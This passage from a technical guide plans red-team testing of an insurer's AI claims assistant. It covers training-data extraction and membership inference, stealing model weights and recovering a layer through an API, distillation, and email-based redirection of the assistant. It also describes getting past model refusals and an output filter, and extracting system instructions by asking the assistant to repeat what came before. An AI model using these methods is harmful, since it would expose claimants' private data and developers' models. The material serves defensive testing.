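| Incoming email | A reply quotes another customer's email (1) | An email redirects the assistant (4) | Nobody decides whose email the assistant may answer (0) | 5 |
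| Payment tool | Payment records expose bank details (0) | The tool pays an invented claim (2) | Nobody can stop payments quickly (1) | 3 |
| Logs | Logs expose customers' data (1) | An intruder alters the log (0) | The log can't explain a decision (1) | 2 |
| Operators | An employee leaks customers' data (0) | A fraudster tricks staff into changing a setting (0) | Nobody takes charge of an incident (3) | 3 |
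| Days | 9 | 12 | 9 | 30 |

Sinha and colleagues advise weighing the harm a weakness could do against the likelihood that someone will exploit it. On that basis, redirection by email gets the most time. Anyone can send an email, a successful attack can move money, and the testers will need many attempts because the model's replies vary. Testing the claim letters for confidentiality comes next, since the insurer can't take back a medical detail once a stranger has it. Three days allow many queries there, because a program can send them to a private copy overnight.

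The three days for operators cover a staged incident, with one day to prepare it, one to run it and one to review it with the staff. Copying of the weights would be a serious loss, but testing for it gets only one day because the insurer's ordinary security tests should already cover access to the storage folder. The search for a backdoor gets two days. More time would probably add little, because the testers don't know what trigger to look for.

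Nine days on governance is reasonable because the insurer doesn't test it elsewhere, although a missing record doesn't itself lose money. The governance tests can also reuse attacks from the other columns. For example, after the testers get a false payment approved, they can ask the compliance department to explain the payment from the log alone. If the insurer had already staged an incident this year, it would be sensible to move the three operator days to email. The division is a judgement, and another competent team could reasonably shift several days.

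The red team will spend no time on seven cells. Most of these are conventional flaws or problems with staff that the insurer's security department should already be testing for, and the red team should check that it is. Harguess and Ward recommend dealing with known problems, such as outdated software, through a routine vulnerability assessment before deeper testing begins. If the insurer has never done one, it should do so first, or the red team will spend expensive days finding missing updates. The final report should list the seven cells as untested so that readers don't assume they passed.

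### How coverage fails

Even when a cell has days assigned to it, the testing may be too narrow. The team might send the assistant 500 emails, all in fluent English, while many of the insurer's customers write in Polish or Urdu. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites research that found most testing was limited to English. The team can address this by recording, for each cell, which languages, file types and kinds of sender it tried.

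The choice of tools also narrows a test. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a red team hired to test a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the building, but they look suspicious if the team is trying to talk its way past the staff. If the bank chooses tools that don't match its priorities, it may end up with a false sense of security. The insurer would make the same mistake if it bought a program that sends thousands of hostile prompts to a model and then assumed the program had tested the payment tool.

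An attack can also span more than one row of the table. An email might cause the assistant to save a note in a customer's file, and the software might retrieve that note a month later and approve a payment because of it. If one tester covers email and another covers retrieved documents, each may see only the half of the attack that looks harmless. The team should let testers follow an attack from one row to another and reserve a day or two of the email testing time for this.

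The table covers only the parts that someone thought to list. Suppose a contractor who prepared the 200,000 letters for training still has them on a laptop at home. The assistant could pass every confidentiality test without anyone discovering those copies. Assessors are more likely to find the laptop by asking staff how the data got from the filing system to the finished model than by running any test on the assistant.

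Results can also go out of date before the test ends. If the supplier delivers a new version of the model on the twentieth day, the earlier findings describe a model the insurer no longer uses. The rules of engagement can require the version to stay the same until the test ends. If an urgent update makes that impossible, the team should repeat its most important attacks on the new version, even if that means dropping a cell.

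## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

The plan for the claims assistant allots three tester-days to testing whether the model reveals the 200,000 claim letters. In an extraction test, the tester tries to recover a letter's text from the model. In a membership inference test, the tester tries only to establish whether a particular letter was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, because anyone who learns that a woman's letter was among the claim letters also learns that she made a claim.

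### Why models memorise

A model can predict most of the tokens in a claim letter from general patterns, such as "sincerely" following "Yours". A claimant's account number follows no such pattern, so training can make it more probable only by storing something specific to it in the weights. This retention of particular examples is called memorisation.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some text and not other text, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025).

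Repetition is one known cause of memorization, because each extra copy of a passage adjusts the model's weights in the same direction again. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found more extractable text as models grew and as passages recurred in the training data. Larger models don't always reveal more, however. In one of the 2025 book tests, slightly more of the novel *Sandman Slim* was extracted from a model with 12 billion parameters than from one with 70 billion, though both amounts were below 0.3%.

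Fine-tuning adds risk because developers often train the model on a small dataset several times, so it processes every claim letter repeatedly even if the file contains no duplicates. Fine-tuning can also make a chatbot reproduce text from earlier training that it would normally refuse to recite, so the insurer might make the supplier's training data easier to extract while teaching the model to write claim letters.

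### How an extraction test works

The usual test is to take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this split as common practice. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough that the model is very unlikely to match them by chance.

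A tester who holds the weights doesn't need to wait for the text to appear. The probability that the model continues a prefix x with the tokens y₁ to y₅₀ is the product of 50 smaller probabilities:

p = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y₅₀ | x, y₁, …, y₄₉)

A tester can get the probability the model assigns to each token of a known passage by running the model over the text once. The product of these probabilities is p, the chance that the model generates the whole passage in one attempt. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% probability, p would be only about 0.5% for a 50-token passage, so a high value for a long passage is strong evidence of memorisation. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance.

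Short matches are much weaker evidence of memorisation than long ones. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some from entries dated after it. For ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was predictable text rather than memorised text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure was text that the model had probably seen elsewhere.

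The comparison also reveals badly designed prompts. For example, a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will repeat an unseen one as readily as one from its training data, so the repetition isn't evidence that it memorized the sentence.

### From fragments to whole books

Early studies extracted fragments of training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word, including rare and sensitive content, by querying GPT-2 without using its weights. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to disrupt ChatGPT's normal chatbot behaviour, then checked its output against a large collection of probable training text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters. Counting such passages doesn't show how much of any one document a model has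 memorised.

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues directly measured how likely 14 models with public weights were to reproduce passages from 200 books. They slid a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second half of each window given the first. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 1% probability covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with at least a 50% probability covered 43.26%. They also generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from its first few words.

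Very little text could be extracted from most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the insurer, this means an average over 200,000 letters could look reassuring even if the model had memorised a handful of claimants' letters almost completely.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't see the model's probabilities and the supplier adds safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, using only their public programming interfaces. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers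 first had to get past refusals by trying many automatically generated variations of the request.

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These shares count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Each comes from a single run with settings chosen for that model, so the table isn't a ranking. Most runs on the in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. The method failed at the first step on a novel published after the models' training, as it should have. GPT-4.1's low figure is weak evidence that it had memorised little, because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

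### A disputed result about fine-tuning

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning services to train GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book and single passages of more than 460 words.

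The headline percentage counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt, so it measures something different from the figures in the table. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words is too short and that a detailed summary may contain the words the model then appears to recall. Cooper also notes that nobody ran the procedure on books published after the models' training. After fine-tuning on invented stories instead of real books, GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result that Liu and colleagues treat as almost no extraction.

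Liu and colleagues did compare the books with unrelated ones and found that scores expected by chance were well below their results, but this doesn't show whether a summary of the tested book supplied the words. Their breakdown supports part of the criticism. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 76.6% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more.

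Cooper does accept the long passages as genuine extraction. For GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline*. So fine-tuning can expose long stretches of earlier training data, at least for popular books, but the 85–90% figure is not a valid recovery rate.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A model can memorise a passage without an attacker being able to extract it in practice, because the probability of generating it may be far higher than for unseen text but still very low. Cooper and colleagues paired each book in Llama's training data with a later book by the same author. They removed quotations from the later book and took the highest probability the model gave any remaining passage as the most that general predictability could explain. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000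 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

They propose reserving "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts. A red team should report the two results separately. A letter that would take a billion emails to extract is of little use to a fraudster with an email account, but it still matters if an intruder copies the weights.

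### Canaries and exposure

Real letters are awkward to test with because they contain real people's details, and the team may not know how often a given fact appeared in training. A canary is an invented record that testers plant in the training data, so they know its exact contents and how many times the model was trained on it.

The exposure measure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), gives a canary a score. Suppose an invented letter contains a random six-digit reference number. There are 1,000,000 candidates for that number, from 000000 to 999999. After training, the team calculates the probability the model gives each candidate in that sentence and ranks them from most to least probable. The score is

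exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. Rank 1,000 gives about 10 bits and rank 500,000 gives 1 bit. A model that had learned nothing about the number would be equally likely to place it at any rank, so only about one canary in 1,000 would score 10 bits or more by chance.

The maximum score depends on the number of candidates. With a million candidates, a canary can score at most 19.9 bits, however firmly the model has memorised it. A top rank also doesn't guarantee that the model would ever write the number in a letter, because other text might be more likely at that point.

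The choice of canary also affects the result. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between strange canaries, which come closer to revealing the worst case, and canaries that resemble the private data, which better indicate the risk to ordinary customers. Planting the same canary several times imitates a secret shared by a small group. Even so, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which planted invented secrets in fine-tuning data, warns against treating its measurements as privacy guarantees for real records.

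The most direct audit is to train a model repeatedly, with and without one canary, but this takes well over 100 training runs. Planting many canaries in a single run takes less compute, but the canaries can interfere with each other and make the leak look smaller than it is. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) presents canaries designed to reduce this interference.

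### Membership inference

A membership test gives each record a score, such as how well the model predicts its text, and classifies the record as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly classifies as members. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

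The strongest tests also use reference models. The tester trains many similar models on random portions of the data, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters for this purpose. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over a large dataset, but rose to 0.797 for one model with ten passes.

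Fine-tuned models may be somewhat easier to attack. In one set of results in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack reached an AUC of about 0.72. It found 30% of members at a 10% false positive rate, and 5.3% at a 1% rate.

Those rates don't give the chance that a positive result is correct, because that also depends on how common members are. Suppose an outsider has 10,000 letters and believes that 1% of them, or 100, were in the training data. Her test has a 5% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags about 5 of the 100 members and about 10 of the 9,900 non-members. The chance that a flagged letter is a member is

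(0.01 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 34%

The test raises her estimate from 1% to 34%, but about two of every three accusations would still be wrong. With the fine-tuning study's rates of 5.3% and 1%, her estimate would rise only to about 5%. If half of the letters were in the training data, about 98% of the original test's accusations would be right.

Identifying a record as part of the training data doesn't imply that anyone can recover its text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack on one model ranked as most likely to be members, of which 713 were in the training data. Even the easiest of those to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

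### Tests that detect the date

Many published membership tests may have measured something other than membership. Researchers who don't know what a commercial model was trained on often treat text from before its training cutoff date as members and later text as non-members, so the two groups differ in date and topic as well as membership. A test on the claim letters could make the same mistake by comparing 2023 letters about a flood with 2025 letters about a heatwave. Any method that could tell the two topics apart would then seem to detect membership.

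Hayes and colleagues summarise several papers that raise this objection. Tests with reported AUCs of around 0.8 relied on such date splits, and in controlled comparisons current attacks often barely beat guessing. *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports that the attacks did worse than baselines that never use the model. These "blind" baselines can succeed only by detecting differences between the two sets of text.

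The objection applies to the Wikipedia comparison of short and long extractions, whose unseen passages came from later entries, but not to the 4,000-model study, which assigned records to training at random. In the Wikipedia comparison, the risk is smaller for 50-token passages, since a change of topic can hardly explain a long exact match. Unlike most outside researchers, the insurer knows which letters it used. If it also kept letters of the same kind and date out of training, it can make a fair comparison.

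### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

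A small ε means the procedure produces almost the same range of models with or without the record. The δ allows a small departure from that rule, and developers set it very low.

The definition directly limits membership inference. If S is the set of models for which an attack would answer "member", the inequality becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of members when ε = 1 and about 5.5% when ε = 4. At ε = 8 the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attack at all. The attack in the worked example, which finds 5% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, would be impossible if ε were below 3.9. Auditors also use the inequality in the other direction. If their attack achieves those rates, ε must be at least 3.9, subject to sampling error. A failed attack proves much less, since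 a better one might succeed.

To get the guarantee, a developer typically limits how much each record can influence each adjustment of the weights, then adds random noise. This takes more computation and usually makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to drop most on unusual cases, because the noise that hides one claimant's rare injury also hides what the model could have learned from it. These steps have to happen during training, so the developer would need to fine-tune the claims assistant again.

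The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If each letter counts as a record and a claimant wrote ten, the guarantee for all her letters together is weaker, at roughly ten times the ε. The insurer should count all of one person's letters as a single record, although this reduces accuracy further. Private fine-tuning wouldn't protect anything in the supplier's original training data.

Removing duplicates is much easier and reduces a known cause of memorisation. The insurer probably has many, such as reminders that repeat an earlier letter with a new date. But removing them sets no limit on the memorisation that remains, and a model can memorise a letter it saw only once.

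An output filter checks replies and blocks text that matches protected material. A developer can add one to a finished system, but the memorised text stays in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues got round a filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing a few settings and rewording their request. A filter can also reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. If it blocks a reply only when the address in it belongs to a real claimant, a stranger who guesses an address can tell from the block that the guess is right.

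Removing duplicates before the next fine-tuning is an easy choice for the insurer. Differential privacy is worth trying if the canaries show substantial leakage, and the trial should measure how well the model handles rare claims. The filter is a reasonable extra safeguard for the email route.

### A test plan for the claim letters

The team tests a private copy of the model and starts a new conversation for each query. Document retrieval is switched off so that the results exclude leaks from retrieved documents, which need their own tests. A program compares the outputs with the letters, so the testers read as few real details as possible.

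1. On the first day, the team writes 2,000 invented letters, each with a random six-digit reference number, and chooses 1,000 of them by lot. It adds 900 of those to the claim letters once and 100 of them ten times. It then fine-tunes the supplier's original model with the insurer's usual settings, overnight if possible. Nobody puts this copy into service.

2. While that runs, the team scores real letters on a copy of the model now in use. It takes 2,000 at random and the 1,000 with the most near-duplicates, and calculates the probability of 50-token passages that contain personal details. It does the same for 999 letters of the same types and months that the insurer left out of training. A letter counts as memorised only if it scores above all 999. An unseen letter would do so about once in 1,000 times, so the team should expect up to three false alarms among the 3,000.

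3. Account numbers are too short for the 50-token test. The team ranks a sample of real ones against 9,999 random numbers of the same length, which allows exposures of up to 13.3 bits, and repeats this for the unused letters. It also scores every flagged item on the supplier's original model. If that model predicts the text equally well, the claim letters probably aren't the source.

4. On the second day, the team measures the canaries' exposure and uses the 1,000 invented letters left out of training to set the false positive rate for a membership test. With 1,000 non-members, 0.1% is the lowest rate above zero that it can observe. The team reports the letters planted once and ten times separately, because an average would hide the effect of repetition.

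5. On the third day, the team takes the ten highest-scoring real letters and tries to extract them through the staging copy of the assistant. The prompts contain only what an outsider might know, such as a claimant's name and the opening line. With 3,000 attempts per letter, the team has about a 95% chance of seeing any text that appears once in 1,000 replies.

If no suitable unused letters exist, the team can use invented ones as controls, but it should say so, because real letters may be more predictable. The team records the model version, the access it had and the number of attempts for every result. If it recovers nothing in step 5, it should report that 3,000 attempts on each of ten letters produced no claimant's details, and still list any letters it found in the weights in step 2.

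## Testing whether the model, its instructions or its users' data can be taken

Besides extracting training data, an attacker can take the model itself in three ways. She can copy the weights file, work out some of the weights from the answers a public interface returns, or train a new model on those answers (distillation). The file gives her an exact copy, including anything the model memorised. Researchers working from the interface have recovered one layer. Distillation produces an imitation, which may behave like the original on the kinds of question she asked but differently on others.

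### Copying the weights file

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, drawing on published cases and interviews with 32 experts. Thirty-three of them, such as using a stolen password, exploiting outdated software or bribing an employee, would work against almost any valuable file. Only five are specific to AI. Three of those are routes into the developer's computers, through flaws in machine-learning software, tampered components or prompts that make a system run code. The other two are extraction through the interface and distillation.

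The methods used to steal a model are more ordinary than the model itself. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model of that kind would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief can also use it without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

Large weight files are easier to protect because they take longer to copy out. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design. Sending out one terabyte takes under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. The fourth of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state-backed groups, includes a hardware limit on outgoing data. Anthropic, the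 developer of the Claude models, announced limits on outgoing data among its security measures in May 2025. Such a limit would help the insurer less. If its model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, the file is 140 gigabytes and could be sent out at the slower speed in about 39 hours, which is less than a weekend.

The attackers have changed since 2024. RAND based its levels on the assumption that a difficult operation needs a well-resourced group. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes lone operators using AI to run campaigns against many victims, work that until recently would have needed a skilled team. In one campaign, an intruder used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Those criminals mostly wanted customer data, and the account comes from a company describing misuse of its own product.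 But the same access would reach a weights file, so RAND's lower levels may now stop fewer attackers than they did when the experts rated them.

The plan for the claims assistant allows one day for this test. The team lists every copy of the weights, including backups and the staging copy, and tries to open each with an ordinary employee's account. It then sends a dummy file the size of the weights out of the network to see whether anyone notices. The repairs are conventional: fewer copies, approval by two people for access, and an interface that lets staff query the model without downloading it.

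### Recovering one layer through the interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used ordinary paid access to recover exact information about the weights of commercial models. The attack exploits the last step before a model picks a token.

By that step the model has reduced the whole prompt p to a list of h numbers, g(p), known as the hidden state. The number h is the model's hidden width. The final layer is a matrix W with l rows and h columns, and it turns the hidden state into l scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

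z = W g(p)

A further calculation turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The smallest version of Llama, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. The matrix therefore has many more rows than the hidden state has entries, so the scores can't vary freely.

For example, suppose a model has four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden state (3, 1) produces the scores (3, 1, 4, 5), and (1, 2) produces (1, 2, 3, 0). A third hidden state, (5, 0), produces (5, 0, 5, 10), which is twice the first set of scores minus the second. Every later set of scores will also be a linear combination of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can conclude that the width is two.

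For a real model, the attacker sends n different prompts and stacks the responses as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

Q = W H

where the columns of H are the n hidden states. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are not mixtures of one another. A product can't have a higher rank than either of the matrices multiplied, and W has only h columns, so rank(Q) ≤ h. If W and H both have rank h, which requires at least h prompts and is then almost always true, rank(Q) = h.

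Rounding makes the mixtures inexact, so the researchers calculated the singular values of Q, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated a width of 2,047. For GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768, it estimated 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

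No commercial interface they knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the model's usual favourite, R. If yᵢ is the log-probability reported for a boosted token i, then

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

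because both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels. Finding a width of about 2,000 takes roughly 2,000 prompts with 2,000 scores each, or a million queries at four scores per query.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
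| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered layer is W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, because a model with a transformed final layer and hidden states transformed to match would give identical answers. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath and no immediate practical use for the one they had. The result matters mainly because it was the first precise theft of any weights from a deployed language model of this type.

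OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers proposed is to refuse requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Their best method without log-probabilities still worked, but it needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 for the original. A tester therefore checks whether an interface offers biases, log-probabilities or both, and whether one request can combine them. The claims assistant replies by email and offers neither. If the insurer has also built a programming interface for its other departments, a developer can remove these features there.

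### Training a copy on the answers

Carlini and colleagues left open whether their attack was a bigger threat than distillation. Judging by the accusations of 2026, distillation is the larger problem for model developers. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but some companies are accused of training on answers from a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

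In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distillation attacks, attributing over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic made larger claims in a June letter to US senators, summarised in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), and again in September. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the September figures for Alibaba, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives those for Moonshot. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI described a separate campaign on 30 September.

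| Accuser | Accused | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Announced 23 February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| Anthropic | Alibaba | May to July | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 | Over 23 million |
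| OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, for a significant part | 1 to 28 July | Over 15,000 users | 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July; no total |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. The lower account count in the later row may cover only the busiest days.

All of these numbers come from the companies making the accusations, which compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic bases its February attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Nobody outside these companies has been able to check the logs. Anthropic, which already supported US export controls on chips, cites the campaigns as a reason for them.

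Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September claims. China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral, common technique, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-owned Global Times. When US officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model in July, some independent researchers were also sceptical and pointed to the lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

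The NSA, CISA and FBI sided with the companies in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese firms and calls distillation the core of their strategy. But the models it lists as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, months after R1. A claim in October that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rests largely on anonymous sources, and International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes it as unverified.

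The companies can see their own traffic, so the counts are fairly good evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale, but weaker evidence of who did it. Almost nothing is known about how much the copying improved the accused companies' models, because measuring the improvement would require training records that only the accused companies hold.

### Why copying looks like ordinary use

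At Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 3,500 accounts would average about 850 each. That is heavy use, but a programmer running several coding agents could approach it. In OpenAI's case, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests over two days, or about four each, which is fewer than many people send in a morning.

The content of a prompt is no clearer a sign of copying. One typical prompt published by Anthropic asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, and it becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Resellers make the coordination harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. According to Internazionale, Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained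 on the replies. Those questions would look like ordinary use because real users had written them.

Even a good detector of model copying would flag many innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 are copying the model, and its detector finds 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 copiers and about 50,000 legitimate accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers to make the data less valuable. If the provider did this to every flagged account, then at these invented but plausible rates, about 11 of every 12 customers receiving altered answers would be innocent.

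Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK. The article's sources say the copiers then moved to OpenAI. Account checks will not stop a company that buys records of other people's conversations, a practice that Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes.

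Someone imitating the insurer's claims letters would do it little harm, but a tester can still send a few thousand varied emails from 50 addresses to see whether any limit applies or anyone notices. The relayed conversations are more relevant to the insurer. The Free Press Journal reports that they carried live credentials for a Russian government database to Anthropic's servers without the users' knowledge. A company that rents a model through a reseller should find out whose computers process its customers' letters, which it can't learn by testing the model's answers.

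### Leaked system instructions

A customer can email the claims assistant and ask it to repeat, summarise or translate everything that came before her message. The system instructions are part of the same sequence of tokens, so the model may copy them out. A tester who has the real text can measure how much of it appears and after how many attempts. An outsider has to consider that the model may have invented the instructions it produced. Wording that recurs in several fresh conversations is more likely to be genuine.

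Security guides differ on how to classify the extraction of a model's instructions. Kiribuchi and colleagues place it under prompt injection, while OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gives "System Prompt Leakage" its own entry in its 2025 list for language-model applications.

It is debatable whether the leak is a weakness when the text contains no secret. In its entry, OWASP advises developers neither to treat the instructions as secret nor to use them as a security control, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. If the insurer's instructions are only "be polite and answer in plain English", a customer gains nothing by reading them.

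However, instructions can be useful to a fraudster without containing a password. If they tell the assistant not to ask for photographs on claims under £200, a fraudster who learns this will claim £190. The threshold was a secret and should never have been in the instructions, but the claims department didn't think of it as one when it wrote them. A red team is useful for noticing such secrets.

The team should ask what the leaked instructions let a reader do that she couldn't do before. If they let her do nothing new, and the insurer doesn't treat the text as confidential, the team should report the leak as an observation, not a finding. The leak in the photograph example is a finding, and the insurer can fix the problem by moving the rule into the payment software and adding random checks below the threshold. Telling the model to keep its instructions secret only makes extraction take longer,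 and a filter that looks for the exact wording will miss a translation into Welsh.

### Documents the customer may not read

The program that searches for documents to give the assistant usually needs permission to read every file. If it doesn't also check which files the user may read, a question about flood damage can bring up another customer's flood claim. The model can't fix this, because it can't reliably identify whose document it has received.

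The team creates two fictitious customers and puts a distinctive phrase in the second one's file. Writing as the first customer, it asks questions close to that phrase and checks both the retrieved passages and the reply. If the phrase reaches the model's input but not the reply, the team has still found a weakness, because a differently worded question might make the model reveal it. The team should repeat the test after someone loses access to a document, because the search index may keep an old copy.

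This is a conventional flaw by the three sorting questions. A programmer can make the search exclude forbidden files before anything reaches the model. The check must use an identity that the software has verified, because the sender's address on an email is easy to forge. Testers can use the same invented customers to check whether one person's emails appear in replies to another or in logs that too many staff can open.

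### Text rebuilt from stored embeddings

The search compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The insurer stores one for each passage in its files. Because embeddings look like meaningless decimals, people can easily mistake them for anonymous data.

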